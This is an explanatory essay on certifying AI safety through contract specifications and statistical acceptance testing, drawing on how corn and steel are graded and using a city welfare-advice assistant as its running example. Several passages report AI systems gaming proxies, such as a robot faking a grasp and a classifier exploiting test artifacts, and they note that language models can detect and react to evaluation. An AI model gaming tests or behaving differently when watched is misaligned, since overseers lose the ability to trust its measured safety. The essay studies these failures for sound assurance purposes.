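# Certifying the safety of AI systems by contract specification and testing

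## How buying by grade, sample and test works

Buying by specification means agreeing in writing what goods must be like, testing some of them, and paying only if they pass. This lets people trade goods they have never seen. An importer can order a shipload of American corn by naming a grade, and a builder can order steel plate by citing the number of a published standard. A specification is the written statement of what the goods must and must not do, and under which conditions. A grade is a named quality class, such as U.S. No. 2, which an inspector assigns from test results by a published rule. An acceptance test is the test a delivery must pass before the buyer takes it and pays.

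It is much less clear whether the same method can establish that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe. Suppose a city wants to buy an assistant to advise residents on welfare benefits. It expects 1,000,000 conversations a year and will tolerate seriously wrong advice in at most 1 in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 a year. This is a limit on the failure rate, the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which the system does what the specification forbids. The city can't see the failure rate by looking at the product, but people build bridges from steel plate even though they can't see its strength.

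### Corn and steel

The federal *United States Standards for Corn*, published in the eCFR, defines five numbered grades and a residual class for corn that fails all five. U.S. No. 2 corn must weigh at least 54 pounds per bushel. At most 5% of the kernels may be damaged in total, at most 0.2% may be damaged by heat, and broken corn and foreign material together may make up at most 3%. The rules also fix the measuring method, since two inspectors with different sieves would get different percentages from the same corn. Broken corn is whatever passes through a sieve with round holes 12/64 of an inch across but stays on top of one with 6/64-inch holes, and the rules specify the thickness of the metal and the spacing of the holes.

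A sieve can't detect mouldy kernels, though. A trained and licensed inspector checks 250 grams of corn for damage by eye, according to the U.S. Grains Council's *Corn Grading Factors*. So a grade can rest partly on human judgement, which is encouraging for a city that will need somebody to judge what counts as "seriously wrong" advice.

The U.S. Grains Council's *Corn Export Cargo Quality Report 2016/2017* describes how inspectors check a cargo against a foreign buyer's contract. The exporter gives government-supervised inspectors a load order, which repeats the grade, moisture limit and special terms in the contract. As the corn moves towards the ship, a mechanical sampler diverts a portion every 200 to 500 bushels (roughly 5 to 13 tonnes). Inspectors combine the portions into batches called sublots and grade each one. They typically check that the cargo is good enough on average and reasonably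 uniform. A sublot that breaks the uniformity rule goes back to the elevator or gets its own certificate. Sampling from the moving stream matters because corn settles unevenly in a truck or a hold, so a scoop from one spot can misrepresent the load.

Feed & Grain's *US corn export cargo quality meets or exceeds No. 2 grade standards* covers 430 samples from export shipments of the 2025 crop. Their average met or beat the U.S. No. 2 standard on every factor. Individual cargoes can still fall below the standard when the average meets it, so each buyer wants a certificate for their own cargo.

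Steel is bought in much the same way, with a tension test in place of the sieve. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Carbon Structural Steel* (2014), a common specification that engineers know as A36, requires a yield point of at least 36,000 pounds per square inch, among other limits. The yield point is the stress at which the steel first stretches without any increase in load. The mill sends a test report with the steel. According to AISC's *Steel Solutions Center*, an advice service for builders, the report must include the grade, the number of the batch of molten steel, and the results of the tension test and chemical analysis.

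Mills leave themselves a margin above the specified minimum strength. R. L. Brockenbrough & Associates' *MTR Survey of Plate Material Used in Structural Fabrication* (2001) covers 14,900 test results for A36 plate up to three-quarters of an inch thick. The average yield point was 46,900 psi, 30% above the minimum, with a standard deviation of about 4,800 psi. The firm removed every result below the specified limits before the analysis, because the mills said that they shipped only steel that passed. The survey therefore doesn't show how often mills make steel that fails.

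Test results also depend on where the test piece comes from. *Characterization of the Material Properties of Rolled Sections* (Jaquess, 1998) reports tests on 17 beams from four mills. The yield strength of a beam's flange, its flat outer part, was generally about 95% of the figure in the mill's report. Designers can accept this gap because it is small and they know about it.

Some properties that matter are hard to test directly, and there the industry uses a proxy: something measurable that stands in for a property that nobody can measure directly. Suwan, Manuel and Frank (2003), in *Statistical Analysis of Structural Plate Mechanical Properties*, discuss two. Fracture toughness is a steel's resistance to a crack that runs through it, and mills gauge it indirectly with the Charpy test, in which a hammer breaks a small notched bar and a technician records the energy that the bar absorbs.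 For ease of welding there is a number called the carbon equivalent, which a mill can work out from the percentages of each element by weight:

CE = C + Mn/6 + (Cr + Mo + V)/5 + (Ni + Cu)/15

A higher number means the steel is harder to weld and more likely to form brittle structures. Engineers can get the number without welding anything, and they trust it because they know the mechanism behind it. No one knows the mechanism behind most scores that AI systems receive.

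### When the method works, and how AI can break it

Buying by grade, sample and test depends on four conditions: someone can measure the property itself or a proven proxy for it, the sample resembles the rest of the goods, the test conditions resemble those of use, and the item does not react to being inspected. Any of these conditions can fail for an AI system.

Proxies for an AI system's behaviour can fail in a way that has no close parallel in steel, because the system can learn to satisfy the proxy without doing the task. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping. The people giving feedback were scoring how the grasp looked, and this was the easiest way to get a good score.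 If the city used residents' satisfaction as its proxy for correct advice, a system could score well by being pleasant and confident, even if its advice was wrong.

Corn is sampled because it differs from one part of the hold to another. Every copy of a model is the same file, but its conversations differ, so testers have to sample those instead. The city's "lot" is next year's million conversations, none of which exist on the day of the test. Testers have to use old enquiries or make up new ones, and neither will include questions about a rule that the legislature changes in June. The supplier may also replace the model after the test, leaving the city with a model that the test didn't cover.

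The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which someone makes a safety claim. Car makers can reproduce such conditions fairly easily in tests. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, points out that a test crash gives a good, if imperfect, idea of a real one. But an image classifier that Korzekwa describes scored extremely well because its test images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and it had learned to tell them apart by the delay. It would lose that ability in a setting without the delay. Similarly, a benefits assistant could do well on tidy, complete questions but badly with residents who leave out the fact that decides their case.

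Corn does not react to inspection, but manufactured goods sometimes do. The Cold Takes essay cites Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Korzekwa gives an example in which, unlike at Volkswagen, nobody planned the deception. A researcher who was evolving simulated organisms wanted to stop them from replicating faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they met them. Language models can also respond to signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

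Some of these problems are harder to fix than others. A buyer can improve a poor sample or an unrealistic test with money and care, but if a system behaves differently whenever it is tested, more tests of the same kind don't help. How much this matters depends on the harm. Korzekwa and the Cold Takes essay are mainly concerned with advanced systems that pursue their own goals, and the essay grants that testing for something like toxic language is relatively straightforward. Wrong advice about housing support is more like toxic language than a hidden goal, so the city has a better chance of catching it through testing than those arguments might suggest.

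### Metal rods and language models

The city's test can be sound and still measure the wrong thing. David Manheim, who writes on AI risk and policy, illustrates this by comparing language models to metal rods. A maker can rate a rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. An engineer can then test whether the rod stays within its limits. It may pass in one temperature range and fail in another.

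Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification is right for the job. Manheim argues that language models usually can't be verified because nobody has written down what the model must do, what it must never do and where people should not use it. Safety audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) go through lists of known faults, which is useful but different from checking a rod against its rating. Manheim concludes that a model released to the public without such a standard is unsafe.

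One objection is that a rod is just as strong whether or not a standard for it exists. That seems right, and "unsafe" is probably the wrong word for something whose safety is unknown. But this makes little difference to a buyer, who is paying for grounds to rely on the rod and has none without a standard. A second objection is that safety belongs to a particular use of a model and not to the model itself. This helps the city, because it is buying an assistant for one job and can write a specification for that job even if nobody could write one for a language model in general.

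A product such as steel plate can pass verification but fail validation. Suwan and colleagues note that two widely used grades of structural plate, A572 and A588, have no minimum for Charpy toughness, while the specification for bridge steel has one. A plate could meet every requirement of A572 and still be a bad choice for a welded bridge. The city would make the same mistake if its specification counted only false statements about benefit rules. It would then accept an assistant that never states a false rule but also never mentions that the deadline is on Friday.

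The vocabulary varies, which can confuse someone reading a certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's terms, defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about past events or results, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Neither definition quite covers the engineer's question of whether the specification was right in the first place.

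### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Specification and testing matter most where buyers cannot judge quality themselves. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sets out the usual classification of goods. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

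That ignorance seems to harm buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This evidence is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other families in more than medical knowledge.

An AI system's price and speed are visible immediately, but according to *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI providers, users often get only an imperfect view of its reliability even after using it. For example, if the benefits assistant wrongly tells a resident that they do not qualify, the resident does not apply and has no reason to complain, so the city never learns of the error. Even an official who watched 100 conversations could easily miss the problem.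 If the system failed in 1 in 200 conversations, five times the city's limit, the official would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

*AI Certification* (2021) classes fairness, privacy and safety against rare threats as credence attributes, because outsiders can detect them only as trends over many observations. It adds a harder class, "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. Robustness, which means keeping to the specification when inputs vary by chance or malice, fits the credence class. Alignment, which means having the goals and dispositions the system's makers intend even in situations nobody tests, looks closer to a Potemkin attribute.

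*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what happens to a market like this. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would value the same car at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold. But the buyer can see only a price *p*, not the quality. At that price, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is therefore worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of *p*, to the buyer, and nobody will pay *p* for it. A lower price drives out the better cars that remain, and the average car is still worth only three-quarters of the price to the buyer, so no car is sold at any price.

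Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing or certification as defences in real markets, but not all of them carry over to credence goods. A brand gives its owner a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stay away, and a guarantee pays out when the customer can point to a fault, so both depend on someone noticing the failure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a compatible result in their 2006 model, where sellers behave honestly if, among other conditions, the buyer can verify what they supplied or the law makes them liable for supplying too little.

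Labels can help buyers notice bad systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experimental market in which people with varying amounts of information chose between good and bad AI systems. Hidden quality harmed adoption, and partial disclosure showed promise as a remedy. They argue that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably identify the bad systems. That condition is hard to meet, because even in their own experiment an accurate system could be bad if it fell short on a second attribute.

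### From specification to payment

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC classifies it by who carries it out. A mill testing its own steel is first-party assessment, and a supplier's own statement that it has met the requirements is called a declaration. Testing by the buyer is second-party assessment. Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that requirements are met, such as the corn inspector's certificate that the importer relies on.

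The city's purchase would go roughly as follows. The city writes a specification, including the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the operating conditions. Where it cannot measure wrong advice directly, it chooses a proxy, such as experienced caseworkers' verdicts on a sample of transcripts. The supplier declares that the system complies, and an independent body may certify some or all of that claim. The city then uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take the system and pay. A certificate can inform that decision but cannot replace it unless the certifier tested the same system for the same use. A certificate is also not a promise to pay, because under the ISO/IEC definitions a statement of conformity does not by itself give any legal guarantee. The law of sale has its own rules for goods that fall short of their sample.

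Certification has its own credence problem, since the buyer rarely sees the certifier at work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions TrustARC, which claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. It also warns that it may be hard to give useful bounds on whether an AI agent will *ever* break a safety constraint. The city has asked for something weaker, a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate a rate if they agree on which answers count as failures.

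## Writing a safety requirement that can be tested

"The system shall be safe" is a weak contract term because the city could never prove that the supplier had broken it. If the assistant gave one resident advice that caused them to lose their flat, the supplier could point to the thousands of other conversations that went well, and a court would have no figure to judge either side by. A testable clause has five parts: the event that must not happen, the operating conditions, the unit testers count, the maximum failure rate, and the confidence the test must provide.

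### A clause for the benefits assistant

The city's clause could read as follows:

> The assistant shall give seriously wrong advice in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which residents ask about the city's benefits through its website, in English or Spanish, however they phrase their questions. Advice is seriously wrong if a resident who relied on it would miss a deadline, lose or fail to claim at least $100 that the rules in force that day allow them, or receive at least $100 that they must later repay. Leaving out a necessary fact counts as wrong advice. A system that exceeds the limit shall have no more than a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test.

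The $100, the two languages and the 5% are choices, and another city might choose differently.

The forbidden event is a consequence for the resident, so a caseworker judging a transcript can establish what the resident was entitled to, compare that with the advice and estimate the loss. If the clause left "seriously wrong" undefined, two caseworkers would disagree much more often. The sentence about omissions prevents the supplier from counting only false statements as errors.

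The phrase "however they phrase their questions" is part of the operating conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. If the clause covered only neatly typed questions, a supplier could pass the test with an assistant that handled other questions badly.

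The choice of unit can make a limit several times looser or stricter. Suppose the average conversation contains five replies. If the clause allowed 1 bad reply in 1,000, and errors were independent, about 5 conversations in 1,000 would contain a bad reply. The city would get nearly 5,000 bad conversations a year instead of the 1,000 it thought it had agreed to. An hour is a better unit for a system that runs continuously, such as an autopilot.

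Units are easy to mix up. In a worked example about automatic brakes, Levy and Perl borrow a limit from aviation of one failure per billion hours of operation and compare it directly with the chance that a disturbance makes the system misread a single image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one misreading per billion images would mean one in roughly 9,000 hours. The real danger could be much smaller, because a single misread image may not affect the brakes, but a failure rate per hour still can't be compared directly with a probability per image.

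The city's limit permits 1,000 seriously wrong answers a year, or nearly three a day, and councillors may be reluctant to approve it. But a limit of zero couldn't be verified, because no finite test can distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in ten million conversations. Leaving out the number wouldn't prevent any errors. The limit only determines whether the city accepts the system, so the city can still require the supplier to correct every error that is found.

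The last part of the clause, the required confidence, limits the chance that an unsafe system passes by luck. Even a system well over the limit can get through 100 test conversations without a failure. The city sets a 5% cap on the chance that a system over the limit passes, which statisticians call the consumer's risk. To meet that cap, the testers must use a larger sample.

### Fixing the limit before the test

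Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to set such limits publicly before testing begins. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it, ε. In the second stage, testers sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ. Anyone can later repeat the test with the same δ and ε to confirm or overturn the certificate.

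Levy and Perl separate the stages because engineers can measure how often a system fails, but not how often it should be allowed to fail. They compare δ, the allowed failure rate, to a speed limit: drivers who obey it still have accidents, and society accepts some of them in return for getting around. They argue that developers shouldn't set δ, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set it for AI. Setting the limit before testing also matters because a supplier who saw the results first could propose a limit that its system had already met.

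For the city's purchase, the council could act as the authority. It should also fix the confidence level in the first stage, although Levy and Perl do not list this among the first-stage decisions. They accept that a certified system always has some chance of exceeding δ, and that chance depends on the confidence level. A supplier would find it much easier to keep a 60% upper bound below 1 in 1,000 than a 95% one. RoMA, the statistical tool they recommend for the second stage, suits images better than language, but the city can adopt the two stages without it.

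A single limit can hide a great deal, so Levy and Perl also propose a "risk budget". It divides the total among the different conditions that the system will meet, and weights each by how often it arises:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is the exposure weight, the frequency of condition *i*, and P(failure | εᵢ) is the probability of failure in that condition. In the braking example, the conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The noise is always present, so it has a weight of 1 and overlaps with the other two, which makes the sum an approximation. The city can avoid the overlap by putting each conversation into exactly one category. With invented but plausible figures, its budget might look like this:

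| Kind of query | Share of conversations | Conversations a year | Highest failure rate | Failures allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, forms and payment dates | 60% | 600,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 150 |
| Eligibility and amounts | 30% | 300,000 | 1 in 500 | 600 |
| Appeals and sanctions | 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| All conversations | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the formula, 0.6 × 0.00025 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.001, which equals δ. Without the separate limits, all 1,000 failures could occur in conversations with people who have appeals. The assistant would then be wrong in 1 in 100 of those conversations and still comply with the contract.

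The weights are forecasts, though. Suppose the legislature cuts a benefit, and appeals rise to 30% of conversations while simple queries fall to 40%. An assistant that performs exactly at the limit for each kind of query would now make 100 + 600 + 750 = 1,450 serious errors a year, which is 45% over the city's overall limit, even though the assistant is no worse than before. The contract must therefore state whether the supplier has to meet the separate limits, the overall limit or both, and who bears the risk of a bad forecast.

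The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. Someone who goes to the wrong office and misses a form's deadline counts the same as someone who loses an appeal over their home. The city could tighten the failure limit for appeals to 1 in 1,000. That would cut the permitted failures on appeals from 250 to 100, but testers would need many more sample conversations about appeals to check that the system meets the limit.

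### Clauses without a threshold

Recent government contract language mostly lacks these numbers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that restricts federal agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the US government, first tried to write this into its contracts in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required an AI system to be "truthful" when users asked for factual information or analysis, and to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

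The GSA's earlier draft only required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models followed the principles. The June draft removed that qualification, so suppliers would have had to ensure it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also stopped citing diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Neither draft set a failure rate for "truthful" or "neutral".

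"Truthful" is the easier of the two to fix. The March draft already roughly identifies the forbidden event and gives some of the operating conditions, but it has no unit, rate or confidence level. Read literally, it allows no false answers, and any language model in wide use would violate it within days. Officials probably wouldn't cancel a contract over one false answer. They would decide how many were too many after seeing them, so the supplier couldn't know the limit in advance.

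A requirement that the assistant be "neutral" doesn't identify an event to test for. People who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral, so the drafter would need a narrower requirement. For example, a clause could forbid the assistant from changing its advice when a resident mentions supporting one party or the other. Testers could send pairs of questions that differ only in the party and count the pairs in which the advice differs. This would only be a proxy for neutrality, because it would miss a model that gave everyone the same slanted answer, but the buyer and the supplier could both tell whether the clause had been met.

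The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for software companies, told the GSA that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were too unclear to turn into technical measures. That seems right, although some of its members would have had to comply with the requirement. It proposed asking suppliers only for "commercially reasonable efforts", which would make the duty easier to meet but no clearer.

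The GSA made a similar change. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the agency's clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Under the new wording, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, suppliers must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. An auditor can at least examine those efforts. But the city could buy an assistant on these terms, find that it was seriously wrong in 1 in 50 conversations, and have no claim if the supplier had made reasonable efforts.

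The European Commission's template for public buyers, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), comes closer to a testable clause. This working document requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity", and an annex adds that the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The annex's phrase is hard to enforce because a supplier can nearly always do more by spending more. However, the template also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and it includes a blank annex for the buyer to describe the required accuracy. The city could put its five-part clause there. If it leaves that annex blank, it has no accuracy figure to enforce.

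Another gap in the European template is that it requires the supplier to reduce the remaining risk only to a level "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". Levy and Perl would give this decision to a public authority. A buyer who agrees with them would need to change that wording as well as fill in the annex.

### Can a specification ever be complete?

Some critics think that better drafting would not solve the problem. Manheim's *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, the source of the comparison with metal rods, argues that language models lack a specification because their uses are uncertain and people keep discovering new kinds of failure. *Safe AI* (2022) makes a similar point about certification in aviation and the car industry, which requires a correct and complete specification before a system operates. But people mainly want AI for situations they can't fully describe in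 advance. If the city had known exactly what residents would ask, it could have bought a web form instead.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further, arguing that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever harm depends on something outside the specification, such as people's values. In the paper's information-theoretic terms, H(O) is the uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful, and I(O;I) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young claims that I(O;I) is always smaller than H(O). In one illustration, people's judgements of 1,000 medical cases contain 0.8 bits of uncertainty and a system's predictions account for 0.4 bits, so half of the uncertainty remains.

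The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't work. It assumes that harm lies outside the specification and concludes that the specification must lack some information about it. But benefit rates also lie outside the specification, in legislation, and a drafter can copy them into it exactly. Information theory by itself shows only that I(O;I) can't be larger than H(O), which doesn't rule out the two being equal.

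Young's example of medical triage is more persuasive than the theorem. A system told to minimise harm may have to choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. A contract deals with such disagreements by specifying one answer. A resident on a very low income could suffer badly from losing $60, so the city's $100 threshold doesn't mark the exact boundary of serious harm. But both parties know what the threshold is, and the city can change it in the next contract.

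*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to promises about the indefinite future. A system could run some computer program and do something forbidden if and only if the program finishes. That system is safe forever exactly when the program runs forever. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, so no general method can correctly certify every such system. The result doesn't apply to a fixed period, because a tester can simulate the system for that long. The city only wants a promise about a year, but it can't simulate that year because it doesn't have next year's questions, so it has to estimate a failure rate from a sample instead.

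These arguments are much weaker against a narrow claim about one use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) observes that developers of AI services for a single task can often define safety in terms of that task, while a general assistant may need a broad definition of harm. Manheim also wants standards for specific applications, so the objection and the reply are closer than they first appear. When a reader objected that a metal rod is far simpler than a language model, Manheim answered that cars are also complicated and still have clear safety standards. But a car's purpose is well understood, unlike that of a general-purpose model. The city can give the model a defined purpose by buying an assistant for one job.

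The narrow clause also avoids the difficulty that *Safe AI* raises, because it gives a rule for judging any conversation and describes the population they come from, instead of listing the questions that residents may ask. If testers draw a fair sample from that population, it will include some questions that nobody at the city had thought of.

This reply gets weaker as the job gets broader. An AI system might, for example, found and run a company by itself for years. Its owners would want it because it will do things they haven't imagined, in markets that may not exist yet. Testers would have no population of typical cases to sample, and results from today's conditions could be a poor guide to behaviour in very different ones. The owners could still write a narrow rule, such as a ban on breaking the law, but they couldn't test it in the situations that worry them most. Some failures might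 also be impossible to undo, in which case it would be wrong to ask for a tolerable failure rate.

### What the narrow clause leaves out

A resident may ask the benefits assistant whether to stop taking a medicine. The city's limit doesn't apply, because the question isn't about benefits, but a general-purpose model may well answer it. The city can narrow this gap by adding a second clause that requires the assistant to pass such questions to a member of staff and sets a separate failure rate for doing so. It could also buy a less general system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that simpler models may be the more logical choice in many safety-critical settings. For example, ordinary software could calculate what a resident is owed, and the language model would only interpret the question and explain the result. The assistant would then be easier to specify but less helpful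 with unusual cases.

Even within benefits advice, the limit is an average. If 50,000 of the conversations were in Spanish and all 1,000 failures occurred there, Spanish speakers would get seriously wrong advice 1 time in 50. Levy and Perl state that their framework doesn't address fairness. The city could set a separate limit for each language, as it did for each kind of query, but only for groups it thinks of. The average also doesn't reflect timing. A thousand unrelated mistakes over a year count the same as one wrong rule that the assistant repeats to 1,000 residents in a week, though the repeated error could overwhelm the appeals office.

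Some harms need their own clause because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high. If the assistant revealed one resident's records to another at that rate, there would be 1,000 privacy breaches a year. The city could set a limit of 1 in 10 million, but it would struggle to test enough conversations to check it, so it might have to rely on restricting what the assistant can access.

The clause also covers the assistant only as an adviser. The same model might behave quite differently with access to the payment system, and a low rate of wrong advice is little evidence of how it would behave then. If the city later lets the assistant submit claims for residents, the operating conditions will have changed, and the city will need a new clause and a new test.

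## Deciding how many tests are enough

Under the city's clause, an assistant that gives seriously wrong advice in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations must have at most a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. The simplest way to meet this requirement is a zero-failure plan, in which testers hold a fixed number of conversations with the assistant and the city accepts it only if none contains seriously wrong advice.

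### The zero-failure plan

If the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting through any one of them. If the conversations are independent, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* of them. The city wants this to be no more than α, its 5% consumer's risk, when *p* is at the limit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, so *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the city needs 2,995 clean conversations. It would need 299 for a limit of 1 in 100, and 29,956 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A buyer can approximate these numbers by dividing 3 by the limit, since ln 0.05 is about −3.

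A stricter limit adds many more tests than extra confidence does. Cutting the consumer's risk from 5% to 1% raises the number of conversations the city must test only from 2,995 to 4,603. Some buyers accept less confidence. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) describes ISO 2859-2, an international standard for one-off deliveries that sets the consumer's risk at about 10%. At that risk, the city would need 2,302 conversations. To show also that the assistant leaks residents' records in at most 1 in 10 million conversations, the city would need about 30 million conversations at its usual 5% risk.

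Holding the conversations costs little, but judging them takes time. At ten minutes a transcript, a caseworker would need about 500 hours to judge 2,995 conversations. An automated judge, a model that decides whether another model's output is a failure, would be cheaper but would add its own errors to the count. Testing a very bad assistant takes less time, because the testers can stop at the first failure. If the assistant is wrong in 1 in 100 conversations, they will find a failure after about 100 on average.

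The 5% applies to a single attempt. A supplier whose system was exactly at the limit would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even with new questions each time. The contract should therefore limit retakes or make each one longer than the last.

### Good systems that fail

The zero-failure plan protects the city well, but it often rejects systems that meet the contract. An operating characteristic curve shows this by plotting the probability of passing against the true failure rate. For the 2,995-conversation plan, the curve falls from 100% for a perfect system to 5% for a system at the contract's limit. A system that fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet the city would reject it about 26% of the time. The city would reject a system with half the allowed failure rate about 78% of the time.

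These are examples of the producer's risk, the probability that a test rejects a system that is good enough. To reduce that risk to 5% under this plan, a supplier would need a system with a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. A high producer's risk also hurts the city, which may turn away the best assistant on offer. Suppliers who expect to fail by bad luck will charge more or not bid.

The city can reduce the producer's risk by allowing some failures in a larger sample. Each plan below gives a system at the limit about a 5% chance of passing:

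| Failures allowed | Conversations | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 1 in 10,000 | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 3% | 61% |
| 22 | 31,500 | almost 0% | 5% |

Allowing one failure requires 1,747 extra conversations, or about 290 hours of a caseworker's time, but it reduces the chance of rejecting the very good system from 26% to 8%. That seems worthwhile for a contract of any size. It's much harder to justify the 31,500 conversations the city would need to be fair to a system only twice as good as the limit.

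The last row comes from a formula in Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p*₀ is the limit, *p* is the failure rate of a system that the buyer wants to accept, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the producer's and consumer's risks. Both *z* values are 1.645 when each risk is 5%. The gap between *p*₀ and *p* is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the sample. *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (Ursini, Poletti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it takes 7,360 trials to tell a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 2%, even though neither rate is especially low.

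### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant gets through all 2,995 conversations without a failure. A system at the limit would have had a 5% chance of doing so well, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant meets the limit. How confident the city should be also depends on how likely it was to be offered a bad system.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the two questions with a likelihood ratio, Λ. This is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. If an unsafe system fails at rate *p* and an acceptable one at a lower rate *rp*, the ratio for *n* clean trials is

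Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts. If the unsafe system fails 1 in 1,000 times and the acceptable one 1 in 2,000, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe system as from the acceptable one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. The evidence is weak because the unsafe system would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. A clean result on the city's 2,995 conversations is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.22, but still leaves an 18% chance that the system is unsafe.

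Clean results become less informative as failures become rarer. If the most that anyone can afford is *N* trials, and a buyer wants a ratio of τ or lower, the lowest failure rate at which a clean test can help is roughly

*p*_min ≈ −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With 100,000 trials, *r* = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 72,000. If failures are rarer than that, a clean run of 100,000 trials can't halve the odds that the system is the worse one. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence. The boundary moves if trials become cheaper, or if the buyer compares the unsafe system with one that is ten times as safe instead of twice as safe. A test that is much more likely to provoke a failure in an unsafe system than in a safe one also needs far fewer trials.

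Kaur derives the required ratio from how bad a mistake would be: τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *O*₀ is the odds before testing that the system is unsafe, and *L* is how many times worse it is to accept an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If accepting an unsafe system is 100 times worse and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. The buyer then needs 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

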